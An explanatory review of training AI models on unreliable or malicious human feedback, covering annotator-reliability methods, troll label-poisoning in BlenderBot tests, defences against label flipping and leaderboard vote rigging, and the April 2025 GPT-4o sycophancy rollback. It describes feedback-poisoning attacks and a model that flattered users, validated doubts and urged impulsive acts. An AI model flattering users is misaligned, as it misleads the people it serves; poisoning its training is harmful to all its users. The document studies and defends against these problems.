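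With one good annotator and two bad ones, the largest model tested still answered 76.5% of PIQA questions correctly, close to the 77.8% it reached when trained on the true answers. Training that ignored who gave each label produced a score of 26.3%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. An annotator who is right only 10% of the time on two-answer questions is systematically choosing the wrong answer, and the model had learned to do the same.

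On labels from real crowdworkers, REALM's benefit depended on how much the workers differed in quality. One test used a dataset of personal attacks on Wikipedia, with labels from the 150 workers who agreed most with the reference answers and the 150 who agreed least. With one label per comment, REALM reached 92.4% accuracy, compared with 84.7% for ordinary training. With all the labels, REALM reached 93.5%, Dawid-Skene 91.6% and majority voting 84.9%. The pool was deliberately extreme, which favours any method that can tell good workers from bad. On a dataset of emotions labelled by trained raters of similar quality, REALM made almost no difference.

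A single number per annotator also hides variation between subjects. In another simulation, each of three annotators was reliable on only one of three sets of questions. A version of REALM with a separate β for each annotator on each set scored 61.4%, compared with 54.9% for ordinary training and 64.8% for training on the true answers. This version still needs someone to sort the questions into sets beforehand. The language models in these experiments were very small by 2026 standards, and a stronger model might resist some bad labels without REALM.

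### Experts who are reliably wrong

If an annotator is wrong nine times out of ten, REALM can at best set β to zero and ignore the labels. This wastes information, because on a two-answer question, someone who is wrong 90% of the time is as informative as someone who is right 90% of the time, provided the system knows to reverse the answers. An expert might produce such labels by misreading a rating scale, or on purpose.

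Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, allow trust to be negative. Their experts compare pairs of movements by a simulated robot, and a reward model learns to score the movements. The method takes the usual formula for preferences and multiplies the gap between the two scores by the expert's trust, t:

probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−t × (r_A − r_B))).

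If A scores 2 points more than B, an expert with t = 1 should prefer A 88% of the time. With t = 0, the probability is 50%, so the expert's choice gives no information about the scores. With t = −1, it is 12%, so the system counts this expert's preference for B as evidence for A.

The system learns the trust values and the scores together. An expert's trust value rises when the expert's choices agree with the current scores, moves towards zero when the choices are unrelated to the scores, and becomes negative when the choices consistently oppose them.

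In one test, a robot arm had to sweep an object into a target, and one of four simulated experts tended to prefer the worse movement. The new method succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for a robot trained on the true reward. An existing method that trusts all experts equally almost never succeeded. Another, which filters out suspicious comparisons regardless of who made them, succeeded roughly half as often as the new method. When that expert guessed at random instead, every method learned something and the differences were smaller.

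An expert who reverses the truth can even be more useful than one who guesses. The researchers trained a walking robot with two reliable experts, two who guessed and a fifth whose type they varied. After 500 comparisons, the robot scored 263 when the fifth expert also guessed and 533 when the fifth reversed the truth. The advantage disappeared by 3,000 comparisons, and it appeared in three of the four pairings that could test this. The expert also has to be consistent. When a simulated expert reversed the truth only a quarter or half of the time, the system did not invert the answers, and its trust in the expert was near zero or slightly above it.

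### Telling an honest majority from a dishonest one

Negative trust creates a serious ambiguity. If the gap of 2 points becomes −2 and the expert's trust changes from t = 1 to t = −1, their product is still 2, so the formula still predicts a preference for A 88% of the time. Reversing the sign of every score and every trust value leaves all the system's predictions unchanged. The system can therefore fit the data just as well when it ranks the best movement as the worst and assigns negative trust to honest experts.

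Comparisons also leave the absolute scores undetermined because, as Liu and colleagues point out, they reveal only differences between scores. Adding ten points to every score leaves the comparisons unchanged. This is harmless because it preserves the ranking, unlike reversing the scores.

The example with 100 questions also has two solutions, because experts with reliabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4 would agree with one another exactly as often as experts with reliabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. The Dawid-Skene method reaches the second solution because it starts from the majority vote, so it relies on the majority usually being right.

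Hosseini and colleagues make the same assumption by starting all scores at zero and trusting all experts equally, so the larger camp decides which way the scores first move. The system found the right direction in all 200 runs with three reliable experts and one who reversed the truth, but went the wrong way in all 200 with one reliable expert and three reversers. When the scores started at large random values, the system was right in only 36% of runs with the reliable majority. Across every possible mixture of ten reliable, guessing and reversing experts, it was right about 99% of the time when reliable experts outnumbered reversers, and failed when reversers were in the majority.

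A few labels from a source already known to be reliable can resolve this ambiguity, but more labels from the same people can't. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that many crowdsourcing platforms test workers on questions with known answers, and that one earlier method for estimating reliability needs such questions to get started. Very few test questions may be enough, because they only have to decide between two solutions. In the example, each test question the first expert gets right favours a reliability of 0.9 over 0.1 by 9 to 1, so three in a row favour it by 729 to 1. The workers must not be able to recognise the test questions, or a dishonest worker could answer those truthfully and lie on the rest.

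A language model's existing knowledge may serve the same purpose. In one of the REALM experiments, all three annotators answered every PIQA question, and two of them were wrong 90% of the time. A model trained on labels from the Dawid-Skene method scored 35.1%, well below chance, while REALM's scored 64.8%. Since the labels alone favoured the two bad annotators, the most likely explanation is that the language model's existing knowledge of everyday physics helped training favour the good one. This result depended on the training settings. When β changed too slowly, the model learned the wrong labels before training could reduce the weight given to the annotators who supplied them. Existing knowledge also can't be relied on for questions that are new to the model, which are often the ones a team most needs experts for.

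Estimating workers' reliability can add little once they have been screened with questions whose answers are known. Shejole and colleagues tested their own version of signed trust on 250,249 judgements about which of two faces was older. The dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed on obvious pairs. Ignoring reliability gave 79.0% accuracy, and estimating it gave 79.2%. The researchers then added simulated spammers until they made up 44% of the workers. Methods that estimated each worker's reliability held up best, while simpler methods lost a good deal of accuracy. Estimating reliability may therefore not be worth the effort for a small group of experts whom a team has chosen and tested. The gain is larger for an anonymous crowd, some of whose members may be trying to mislead the system.

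### When disagreement is not an error

Every method so far assumes that each question has one right answer. Suppose instead 100 people judge whether certain expressions are offensive, and 30 of them belong to a community that the expressions insult. If the same 30 keep disagreeing with the other 70, Dawid-Skene will rate them as unreliable. Signed trust would go further and give them negative values, so each objection from the community would count as evidence that an expression was harmless. Hosseini and colleagues themselves warn against this use, because inverting a dissenter's labels makes sense only when everyone shares the same goal.

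How a team should handle such a split depends on why it asked these people. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles an annotator can have. The first is to extend the designers' judgement to cases they have no time to consider. The second is to give evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. The third is to exercise authority, as a member of a representative group whose decision counts because of who made it. The roles call for different ways of combining labels.

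| Role of the annotator | How to weight the labels | Can the majority outvote a minority? |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | By how well each person predicts what the designers would say | Yes, and the designers can overrule everyone |
| Evidence about a fact | By reliability on that kind of question | Yes, unless the minority is better placed to know |
| Evidence about a community's views | So that the sample matches the community | No, because the split is itself the finding |
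| Authority to decide | By a rule that is fair to those affected, often one vote each | Usually, but a group that always loses may have a claim to more weight |

Coyne gives OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, as an example of extension. Its researchers wrote in 2022 that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they chose annotators partly for agreeing with them. Reliability here means agreement with the designers, who can measure it by labelling some items themselves. The designers have no reason to give way to an annotator who disagrees with them about the tone a chatbot should take.

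Weighting experts by reliability is appropriate for a question that calls for evidence, such as one about a drug dose. The designers would be irrational to ignore a pharmacist who knows more about it than they do. The same reasoning can favour a minority. People often foresee harm to themselves better than outsiders do, so the 30 objectors may be the most reliable judges of whether an expression would hurt people like them. If the question is what the whole community thinks, the useful answer is "30% find this offensive", because reducing it to "not offensive" discards what the team wanted to learn.

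The case for authority is strongest where reasonable people disagree and no fact settles the matter. A single annotator has no right to decide such questions for everyone else, but Coyne argues that a randomly chosen, representative group may have that right if the company agrees to be guided by it. Majority rule is then the natural default, but its usual justification, that people who lose one vote can expect to win others, fails for a group that loses every time.

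One objection is that annotators can't have real authority when the company designs the process and pays them. Coyne replies that governments also create agencies that can act independently of them. The comparison is fair only if the company binds itself to the annotators' decisions, since a panel whose decisions it can discard at will is only advisory.

Whether a company may overrule its experts also depends on which of the three roles they have. OpenAI overruled some of its testers in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o despite their misgivings. A company can freely overrule testers who only extend its own judgement, but if they provide evidence, it needs better evidence on the same question.

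Problems arise when a team mixes the roles without noticing. It may recruit a representative sample to find out what the public considers offensive, then lose that information by dismissing the people who disagree with the designers. High agreement between annotators is a good sign when they report a fact, but the team has no reason to expect it when they represent a divided public. Coyne therefore recommends collecting separate judgements for qualities such as accuracy, tone and offensiveness, and treating each according to the role it calls for.

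This leaves open how much each quality should count in the final training signal, which Coyne regards as a further question of the same kind. It can also be hard to decide which role applies. Coyne would let a representative group decide whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. Others might reply that who won is a fact, and that a vote should not be able to suppress it.

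### Answers that change when the question is repeated

All three roles assume that the annotator has a view to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this assumption is false for much preference data. Decades of survey research show that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that many form a judgement on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. *Position* distinguishes these two kinds of answer from genuine preferences and from answers given by people who misread the task.

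A team can test whether a person's answers are consistent by asking the same question again later, rewording it, or swapping the order of the answer options. It can also ask several questions about the same underlying value and see whether the answers fit together.

Two existing datasets allowed a partial test. In PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot answers, the researchers found 683 cases in which one person rated two nearly identical exchanges. In 20% of them, the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, one annotator scored two requests for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and 0. Overall, 17% of the ratings of equivalent requests in PluriHarms differed by more than 30 points,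 but this figure comes from only three pairs.

Asking an expert the same questions twice also puts an upper limit on their reliability, without an answer key. If the expert gives a different answer the second time on 20% of questions with two possible answers, one answer in each of those pairs must be wrong, so their reliability on all the repeated questions can't be above 90%. Unlike the Dawid-Skene estimate, this limit doesn't depend on other experts' answers, so a dishonest majority can't distort it. The expert's actual reliability may be lower, since they can give the same wrong answer both times.

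Ghafouri and colleagues accept that some of these inconsistencies are ordinary noise, which a better statistical model could account for. For example, a person who prefers answer A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and a team can reasonably train on it. In other cases, they argue, a team should discard or discount answers from people with no opinion and rewrite questions that people misread. They also argue that even a small set of repeated questions would be informative, in reply to the objection that repeats cost too much. Repeats are hard to replace with information about annotators' backgrounds, because demographic, political and psychological characteristics predicted almost none of their inconsistency.

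Removing inconsistent annotators can change the results considerably. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated requests 13 points more harmful on average than the rest, and filtering out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests. The new verdicts are not necessarily better. Someone who rates almost everything as extremely harmful has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may partly select for severity. PluriHarms does not test whether a reward model trained on the filtered ratings would improve.

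Consistency checks also miss differences in how people understand the question. If one annotator always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean comforting, both will pass every check, and their disagreement will look like a difference in values. A team may not discover that they were answering different questions until it asks them what they thought the word meant.

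## A public chatbot with helpful and malicious users

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot aimed at young Americans, and withdrew it within about a day because it was posting offensive messages. Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice-president, wrote in *Learning from Tay's introduction* that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" had exploited a vulnerability. He said Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one.

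Meta took on the same risk in August 2022, when it put a chatbot called BlenderBot 3 on a public website for adults in the United States. The company planned to train later versions on the conversations and on users' ratings. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) describe the design in *BlenderBot 3*. Users could give any message a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and a thumbs-down opened a menu of reasons, such as "off topic" or "rude". Meta collected the feedback and retrained the model in large batches instead of having it learn during conversations, which gave the researchers time to look for bad feedback before it affected the model.

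Paid online workers rated a sample of users' messages and judged 31% of them poor. Of those, 42% were rude or inappropriate, or about 13% of the sample. Most of the other poor messages were off topic, ignored what the chatbot had said or made no sense. People who sent one unsafe message were more likely than others to send another, so a user's past behaviour could help predict whether their next message would be unsafe.

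These figures describe what users wrote, not how they rated the chatbot. When the paid workers judged messages that users had rated, they agreed with 70% of the likes and 79% of the dislikes. The gap may mean little, because the researchers counted a message as disliked if any one of three workers disliked it, which raises agreement with dislikes and lowers agreement with likes.

### From trusting everyone to judging each user

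Nobody knew the intentions of the website's users, so their ratings couldn't show who was lying. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduced SafetyMix, a test with simulated users. Each user supplied about ten messages and labelled each one "safe" or "unsafe", and a small language model learned from these labels to classify messages. The messages came from an existing collection. Crowdworkers had written half of them as ordinary messages and the other half to be hard for a classifier, for instance by being offensive without swearing.

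The researchers mixed "helpers", who labelled everything correctly, with an equal number of one type of "troll" at a time. An ordinary troll reversed 80% of the labels. Other types labelled at random, called everything safe, or called everything unsafe. "Master trolls" reversed labels on hard messages, and "gaslight trolls" submitted only hard, unsafe messages and marked them all safe.

Standard training treats every label as equally trustworthy. The simplest defence checks each label separately. The system divides the training data into parts, trains a model on all but one, and uses it to predict the labels in the remaining part. It repeats this for every part and removes each label that differs from the prediction. Because no outside authority takes part, the model that checks the users' labels has also learned from those users' labels.

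Another defence deletes everything from a user whose labels disagree with the predictions too often. This discards correct labels when a troll labels some messages correctly. A combined method deletes only the users with too many disagreements, then checks the remaining users' labels individually and removes the suspicious ones.

Ju and colleagues also tried a gentler combination, which gives each label a score:

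score = α × (trustworthiness of this label) + (1 − α) × (average trustworthiness of the same user's other labels).

The trustworthiness of a label is the probability that the model assigns to it, and α sets how much the label counts compared with the user's record. Suppose a user marks a message unsafe and the model assigns that label a probability of 0.7, but the user's other labels average only 0.2. With equal weights, the score is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45. If the system removes everything below 0.5, it drops this label, although the label would have passed on its own. If the user's other labels average 0.9 instead, the system keeps even a label with a probability of 0.3, because the score is 0.6. A user who is usually right can therefore sometimes contradict the model.

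The table gives the error rate of the final classifier on messages with correct labels. Safe and unsafe messages count equally, so guessing would give 50%. "Perfect removal" is an oracle that knows which data came from trolls.

| Type of troll | Trust everyone | Judge each label | Judge each user | Judge both | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (helpers only) | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% |
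| Ordinary: reverses 80% of labels | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 8% |
| Master: the same, on hard messages | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 5% |
| Lazy: labels at random 80% of the time | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| Marks everything safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Marks everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| Gaslight: hard unsafe messages, marked safe | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 5% |

Against ordinary trolls, judging each label cut the error from 31% to 19%, deleting whole users cut it to 23%, and judging both labels and users cut it to 12%. The gentler score cut it to 15% and was the only method using a person's record that did no harm when every user was a helper.

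A second test used 527 messages that real users had sent to BlenderBot 3. Taking a user's other messages into account again made it easier to pick out the poor ones. But the users had not labelled anything, so this test doesn't show that the method can find false ratings.

SafetyMix was also very small. Each experiment trained on about 200 messages from roughly 20 users, half of them trolls. A real company would have far more data and probably a smaller share of trolls, but its trolls could study the filter and adapt to it.

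### When the system cannot recognise the lie

Standard training had an error rate of 21% against gaslight trolls. Every method that removed or changed suspicious labels raised it to between 28% and 38%. Only a method that blended users' labels with the model's own predictions, without removing anything, stayed at 21%.

The counts of removed labels suggest why. In an experiment with 200 messages, about 100 came from the trolls, all with false labels. Judging each label separately caught only 12% of these, and 29% of the labels it removed were false. So it removed about 12 false labels and about 29 correct ones.

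The filter checks new labels against what the system has already learned, but the trolls had chosen the messages on which that knowledge was weakest, and their labels had also helped to train the system. Only a tenth of the messages in the original collection were unsafe, so if the helpers' messages had the same proportion, they supplied about ten correctly labelled unsafe messages against the trolls' hundred falsely labelled ones. A model trained on this mixture could easily learn that unsafe messages are safe and then reject the helpers' correct labels. As with the disagreeing experts, these methods need a reliable majority on each kind of message, not just overall.

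This explanation does not fit every result. When the system deleted whole users, it removed 63% of the gaslight trolls' messages and nothing from anyone else, yet this method produced the highest error of all, 38%. Ju and colleagues don't explain why. One possible cause is that the system also used labels from the same users to choose its settings and decide when to stop training, so the trolls could mislead it there too.

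Perfectly removing the malicious feedback lowered the error to 5%, so the helpful users had supplied enough correct information to learn from. The system lacked a way to tell whose labels to use. A few labels from a trusted source would help too, but only if they covered the hard messages.

### What honest users lose

A user may disagree with the system because the system is wrong, and a filter based on disagreement can't tell this user from a troll. Suppose the system classifies a certain kind of message correctly with probability q, a user labels it correctly with probability r, and their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is right, which happens with probability

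q(1 − r) + (1 − q)r.

In this example, an honest user is right 95% of the time and a troll is right 20% of the time. The table shows how often each would disagree with the system.

| User | Where the system is right 90% of the time | Where the system is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, right 95% of the time | 14% | 59% |
| Troll, right 20% of the time | 74% | 44% |

A filter that removes anyone who disagrees with the system more than half the time removes the troll and keeps the honest user in the first column, but does the reverse in the second. At q = 50%, both users would disagree with the system half the time, so their record of agreement would not distinguish them.

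The system might mistake some teenagers' slang for threats. Each time they correct it, their score drops. If the system discards all feedback from low-scoring users, it also loses these teenagers' ratings of messages it understands correctly. The next version still misreads the slang, and the filter now has a record suggesting that people who use that slang give bad feedback. This problem would hardly show up in SafetyMix, because its classifier was right about 96% of the time when every user was a helper.

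Even so, the filters in SafetyMix discarded a lot of good data. Against ordinary trolls, the combined method removed 83% of the troll examples, but 46% of what it removed was not troll data. Filtering was still worthwhile in that case, because the error fell from 31% to 12% and other helpers had presumably supplied messages similar to the good ones it lost. But if only a few people know about a subject, the system may have no other source for the good data it deletes.

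One remedy is to estimate a user's reliability only on subjects where the system has a strong record, and then give that user some trust on other subjects. In the first column of the table, an honest user and a troll look very different after only ten labels. The remedy would protect the teenagers if they also rated ordinary messages, but it wouldn't stop a troll who labels easy messages honestly to earn trust. The system would also have no evidence about a user who submits only hard messages.

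Another remedy is to have people check disputed labels before the system deletes them. Ju and colleagues point to Wikipedia, where editors deal with vandalism, and suggest that engaged users might do the same for a chatbot. This takes time, but a team can spend most of it on cases where several users with good records contradict the system in the same way, because that is where the system is most likely to be wrong.

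### Rude users with honest ratings

Meta's next version, BlenderBot 3x, allowed a test with real user ratings. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) classed about 30% of the users as adversarial because a safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of the messages in their conversations, a threshold they admit is fairly arbitrary. They then had paid workers judge some of the chatbot messages that users had rated.

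| Chatbot messages | Judged good, ordinary conversations | Judged good, adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Not rated by the user | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| Liked | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| Marked inappropriate | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| Marked off topic | 38.8% | 35.6% |
| Marked nonsensical | 54.4% | 48.2% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that many adversarial users still gave genuine feedback. Compared with an unrated message, a like in an ordinary conversation doubled the odds that a message was good, while a like in an adversarial conversation multiplied them by only 1.3. An "off topic" complaint divided the odds by about nine in ordinary conversations and by about six in adversarial ones. A complaint from an adversarial conversation was therefore much stronger evidence than a like from an ordinary one, and a system that deleted all feedback from adversarial users would lose some of its most informative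 ratings.

The researchers next used the ratings to train a reward model that predicted whether a message was good. Trained on about 94,000 ratings from the public, it was right 80.7% of the time. Removing users whose ratings disagreed too often with the predictions raised this to 82.0%. A reward model trained on about 23,000 judgements from paid workers reached 88.8%, and adding the filtered public ratings raised it only to 89.2%. On a separate test of telling safe messages from unsafe ones, adding those ratings lowered accuracy from 90.4% to 87.6%.

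The paid workers' judgements were more useful than all the public ratings together, though there were only a quarter as many. But paid workers also supplied the correct answers for the main test, so it favoured the model that had learned from people like them. Some of the public's disagreement may have been a legitimate difference in taste. Filtering closed only a small part of the gap, which suggests that a few obvious trolls were not the main problem.

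The public ratings were still useful if the system treated them as evidence about messages in general. In tests with a smaller chatbot, training directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings raised the share of its replies judged good from 83.3% to 85.1%. Using the same ratings to train a reward model, which then labelled every chatbot message, raised the share to 89.5%. A reward model also judged the replies, so part of this gain may reflect similarities between the two models. Human judges rated 94.4% of the full BlenderBot 3x's replies good, compared with 85.3% for its predecessor. However, BlenderBot 3x's training used paid workers' judgements as well as the public's.

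### Defences proposed since

In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues found that one ordinary user's ratings can change a model for everyone. A company therefore can't rely on having many honest users, and has to limit each person's influence on the model.

The most basic limits are on who can give feedback and how often. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. According to *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), the site already blocked bots, looked for malicious users and limited how fast anyone could vote. After working with the researchers, it began adding logins and tests to tell people from programs. It also filtered out votes on conversations that mentioned a model's name, because voters aren't supposed to know which models they are judging.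 The researchers estimate that these measures make manipulation much more expensive, and the site's operators said they knew of no attempt to manipulate the rankings.

Such measures also support the user-level scores that Meta tested, which are useful only if the system can recognise the same person again. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) reports that detecting unusual voters helps, but works less well against someone with several accounts. If a person divides 100 false ratings equally among 50 accounts, the system can compare each rating with only one other from the same account. It could give new accounts very little trust, but this would also affect honest newcomers. Requiring a login would lose some honest feedback, since some people will give it only anonymously.

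Other defences work without identifying malicious users. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) considers a common method that trains a model directly on people's choices between two answers, without a separate reward model. Reversing a choice affects training more when the two answers are very different. In the simplified kind of model the paper analyses, the system can calculate that effect before training, without knowing whether the choice is honest. It then removes the K choices that would do most damage if reversed, where K is the largest number an attacker is expected to control.

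Suppose a system trains on ten choices. Reversing either of two of them would shift training by 9 units, and reversing any of the others would shift it by 1. An attacker who controls two choices can shift training by up to 18 units. If the system removes the two most influential choices, the attacker can shift it by only 2. But if there was no attacker, the system has discarded the two choices it could have learned most from.

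In the main experiment, attackers reversed 30% of 160,000 choices. The researchers describe this as a severe test, not an estimate of real attacks. They measured the distance between the resulting model and one trained on honest choices. When the attackers reversed the most influential choices, removing those choices cut this distance from 0.155 to 0.018. Giving them less weight instead cut it to 0.064 and lost less honest data. The benefit was much smaller against an attack with a specific target. A penalty that kept the model close to its starting point gave a distance of 0.130 by itself and 0.118 when the researchers also removed influential choices.

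The method can do more harm than good when attacks are small, because the lost data may matter more than the false choices. It also needs a good guess for K, since the mathematical guarantee fails if K is too low and the system loses more honest feedback than necessary if K is too high. The honest feedback it discards comes from users who chose between very different answers, whether or not they agreed with the model. This is fairer to people who know something the system doesn't, but the system still loses their feedback.

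*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) addresses people's incentives to give false feedback. A training method is strategyproof if nobody can bring the model closer to their own preferences by misreporting them, whatever other people report. Averaging ratings isn't strategyproof. If four people rate an answer 4 out of 10 and a fifth thinks it deserves 6, an honest rating gives an average of 4.4, but a rating of 10 raises it to 5.2. The median, or middle rating, is 4 in both cases. The paper also considers a weaker standard that leaves people a small incentive to exaggerate. Neither standard would stop someone who sincerely wants the model to be offensive, because that person can report the preference truthfully and the standards limit, at most, what they gain by exaggerating it.

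A more drastic defence reduces what a vote can decide. Labiad, Videau and colleagues (2025), in *Tuning without Peeking*, propose a method that makes small changes to a finished model and compares whole versions with each other. In the arrangement they analyse, users vote between two versions, and training receives only the name of the winner. It never sees the users' conversations, and no voter can propose a change. If there are b rounds of voting with s independent votes in each, and an attacker controls m votes per round, the probability that the attacker changes the final model is at most

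b × (2m + 1) / √(2πs).

With ten rounds, a million votes in each and ten false votes per round, the formula gives 8.4%. With 100 false votes per round it gives 80%, and with 1,000 it gives more than 100%, which guarantees nothing. The formula is conservative because it has to cover rounds in which honest users are almost evenly divided. A few false votes can change the result only in those rounds, where users probably consider the two versions about equally good.

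This protection means that the system learns very little from each vote. Users can only choose which version they prefer, so a user who knows that one date is wrong cannot correct it. Labiad and colleagues tested the training method on mathematics problems with known answers, where it improved models of 3 and 8 billion weights in a few hundred evaluations, but they did not test it with live voters. The guarantee also covers only false votes, so the worse version will still win if most honest users prefer it.

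## Public ratings against expert testers: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, after testing it on a small number of users, who honestly preferred it to the existing version. The update was worse, and the company withdrew it within days of the full release because it was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fuller of its two accounts, the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

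OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It watched the early signs over the weekend and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

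### How the new signal weakened the old one

In reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each answer with several reward signals. They cover questions such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (the company's published description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it. The simplest way to combine such signals is a weighted sum:

total reward = w₁ × signal₁ + w₂ × signal₂ + …

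The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give in ChatGPT. It also changed the model's memory and how recent its data was. OpenAI tests many such changes separately and then combines them. Each change in this update had looked beneficial alone, but the company believes together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

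An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Someone asks about a weak business plan, and a candid answer scores 3 points higher than a flattering one on the primary signal. The new ratings signal, after weighting, reduces that lead to 1 point. A different change, tested separately, also reduces it from 3 points to 1. With both changes in place, the flattering answer leads by 1 point and training pushes the model towards it, a problem that neither separate test would have revealed.

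OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without the ratings. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, give a simpler explanation. They report that OpenAI's teams examined the update and found that training had put too much weight on exchanges users liked.

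### The decision to release

Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. So did the A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their ratings, choices and usage with those of other users. But some of the expert testers, staff who know the Model Spec well and spend time talking to each new model, said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so it had to choose between the testers' impressions and the users' approval. It followed the users, and a week later it described this as "the wrong call".

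Accounts differ on how much the testers knew. OpenAI writes that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees told them the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. If so, the testers had identified the specific fault before OpenAI overruled them.

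Testers' vague sense that something is wrong can outweigh a large A/B test if the test can't detect the fault. Suppose one update in ten has a serious behavioural fault, and faulty updates are as likely as sound ones to please users. A good A/B result then has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the probability of a fault at 10%, however many people took part. Suppose also that testers sense something wrong with 60% of faulty updates and 10% of sound ones. Their objection has a likelihood ratio of 6 and raises the probability of a fault to 40%. If the fault is flattery, a good A/B result may even count against the update. If flattering updates win 90% of their A/B tests and sound ones win 60%, a win has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and raises the probability of a fault further, from 40% to 50%.

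If the probability of a fault is 40%, holding back the update is worthwhile when a needless delay would do less than two-thirds of the harm that a justified delay would prevent. That probability depends heavily on how often testers raise false alarms. If they object to half of all sound updates, their objection has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2, and the probability of a fault falls to 12%. In its account, OpenAI doesn't say how often earlier objections had turned out to be groundless, so its critics have the benefit of hindsight. A company could measure its testers' false alarm rate by recording each objection and what happened after the launch.

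Developers can also treat an objection as a reason for delay rather than a veto, and hold the release until someone has built a test for the suspected fault. Building such a test was feasible in this case, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022.

### Why more ratings would not have helped

A thumbs-up is good evidence that a user liked an answer, but weaker evidence that the answer was true or in the user's interest. When ratings are wrong about truth or the user's interest, they tend to be wrong in the same direction, so averaging can't remove the error. If 60% of users prefer a flattering answer to a more accurate one, collecting more votes makes the flattering answer more certain to win.

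Training can then turn a mild preference into a strong habit, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically. In the standard reward model, if 60% of raters prefer an answer that agrees with a user's mistaken belief to one that corrects it, the agreeing answer's score is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Let β measure how hard training pushes towards high scores. It is larger when the penalty for departing from the model's earlier behaviour is smaller. In the simplest case, where all agreeing answers have one score and all correcting answers another, training multiplies the odds that the model agrees by

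e^(0.41β) = 1.5^β.

If the model originally agreed with the mistake 20% of the time, it will agree 27% of the time when β is 1, 65% when β is 5 and 94% when β is 10. The formula does not include the number of raters, so extra ratings only make the estimate of the 60% more precise. The result is the same as if β independent sources had each favoured agreement by 1.5 to 1, although the evidence is a single shared preference.

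The result also depends on how often the model agreed before. If it agreed with a particular falsehood only 0.1% of the time, a β of 5 raises this to 0.8%. Sycophancy should therefore grow most on questions where the model's answers already varied, which are also where a user most needs an independent opinion.

Shapira and colleagues checked how common the bias is in publicly available reward models. They took factual questions on which a simulated user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first one, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others. Human preferences therefore don't always reward agreement, and training on them can make the same model more truthful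 about some things and more sycophantic about others.

Ratings from ChatGPT's users may encourage sycophancy more than ratings from paid workers, because users rate answers to their own questions, which often contain their opinions. The researchers conjecture that this makes reward models more sycophantic than having someone else rate the answers, but they did not test it.

The methods for finding unreliable raters don't help either, because they depend on most raters being reliable, and here a person who marks flattery down would look unreliable. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) similarly argues that paid raters' shared working conditions may bias them all in the same direction, and that checks based on agreement do not remove this bias.

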